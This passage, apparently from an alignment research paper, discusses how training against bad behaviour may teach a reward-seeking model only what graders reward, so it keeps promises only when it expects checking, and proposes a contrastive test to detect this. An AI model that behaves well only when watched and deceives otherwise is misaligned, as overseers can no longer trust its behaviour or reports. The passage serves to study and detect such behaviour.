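Reward-seeking makes this check harder. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing a reward-seeking model for bad behavior may teach it only what graders reward in that setting. A model that keeps its promises because it values honesty would pass an ordinary test, but so would one that keeps them because it expects a grader to check. Repeating the contrastive experiment after the repair could help distinguish them. If the model starts breaking promises once it believes graders reward finishing the task, the repair changed its beliefs about graders and not its willingness to deceive.
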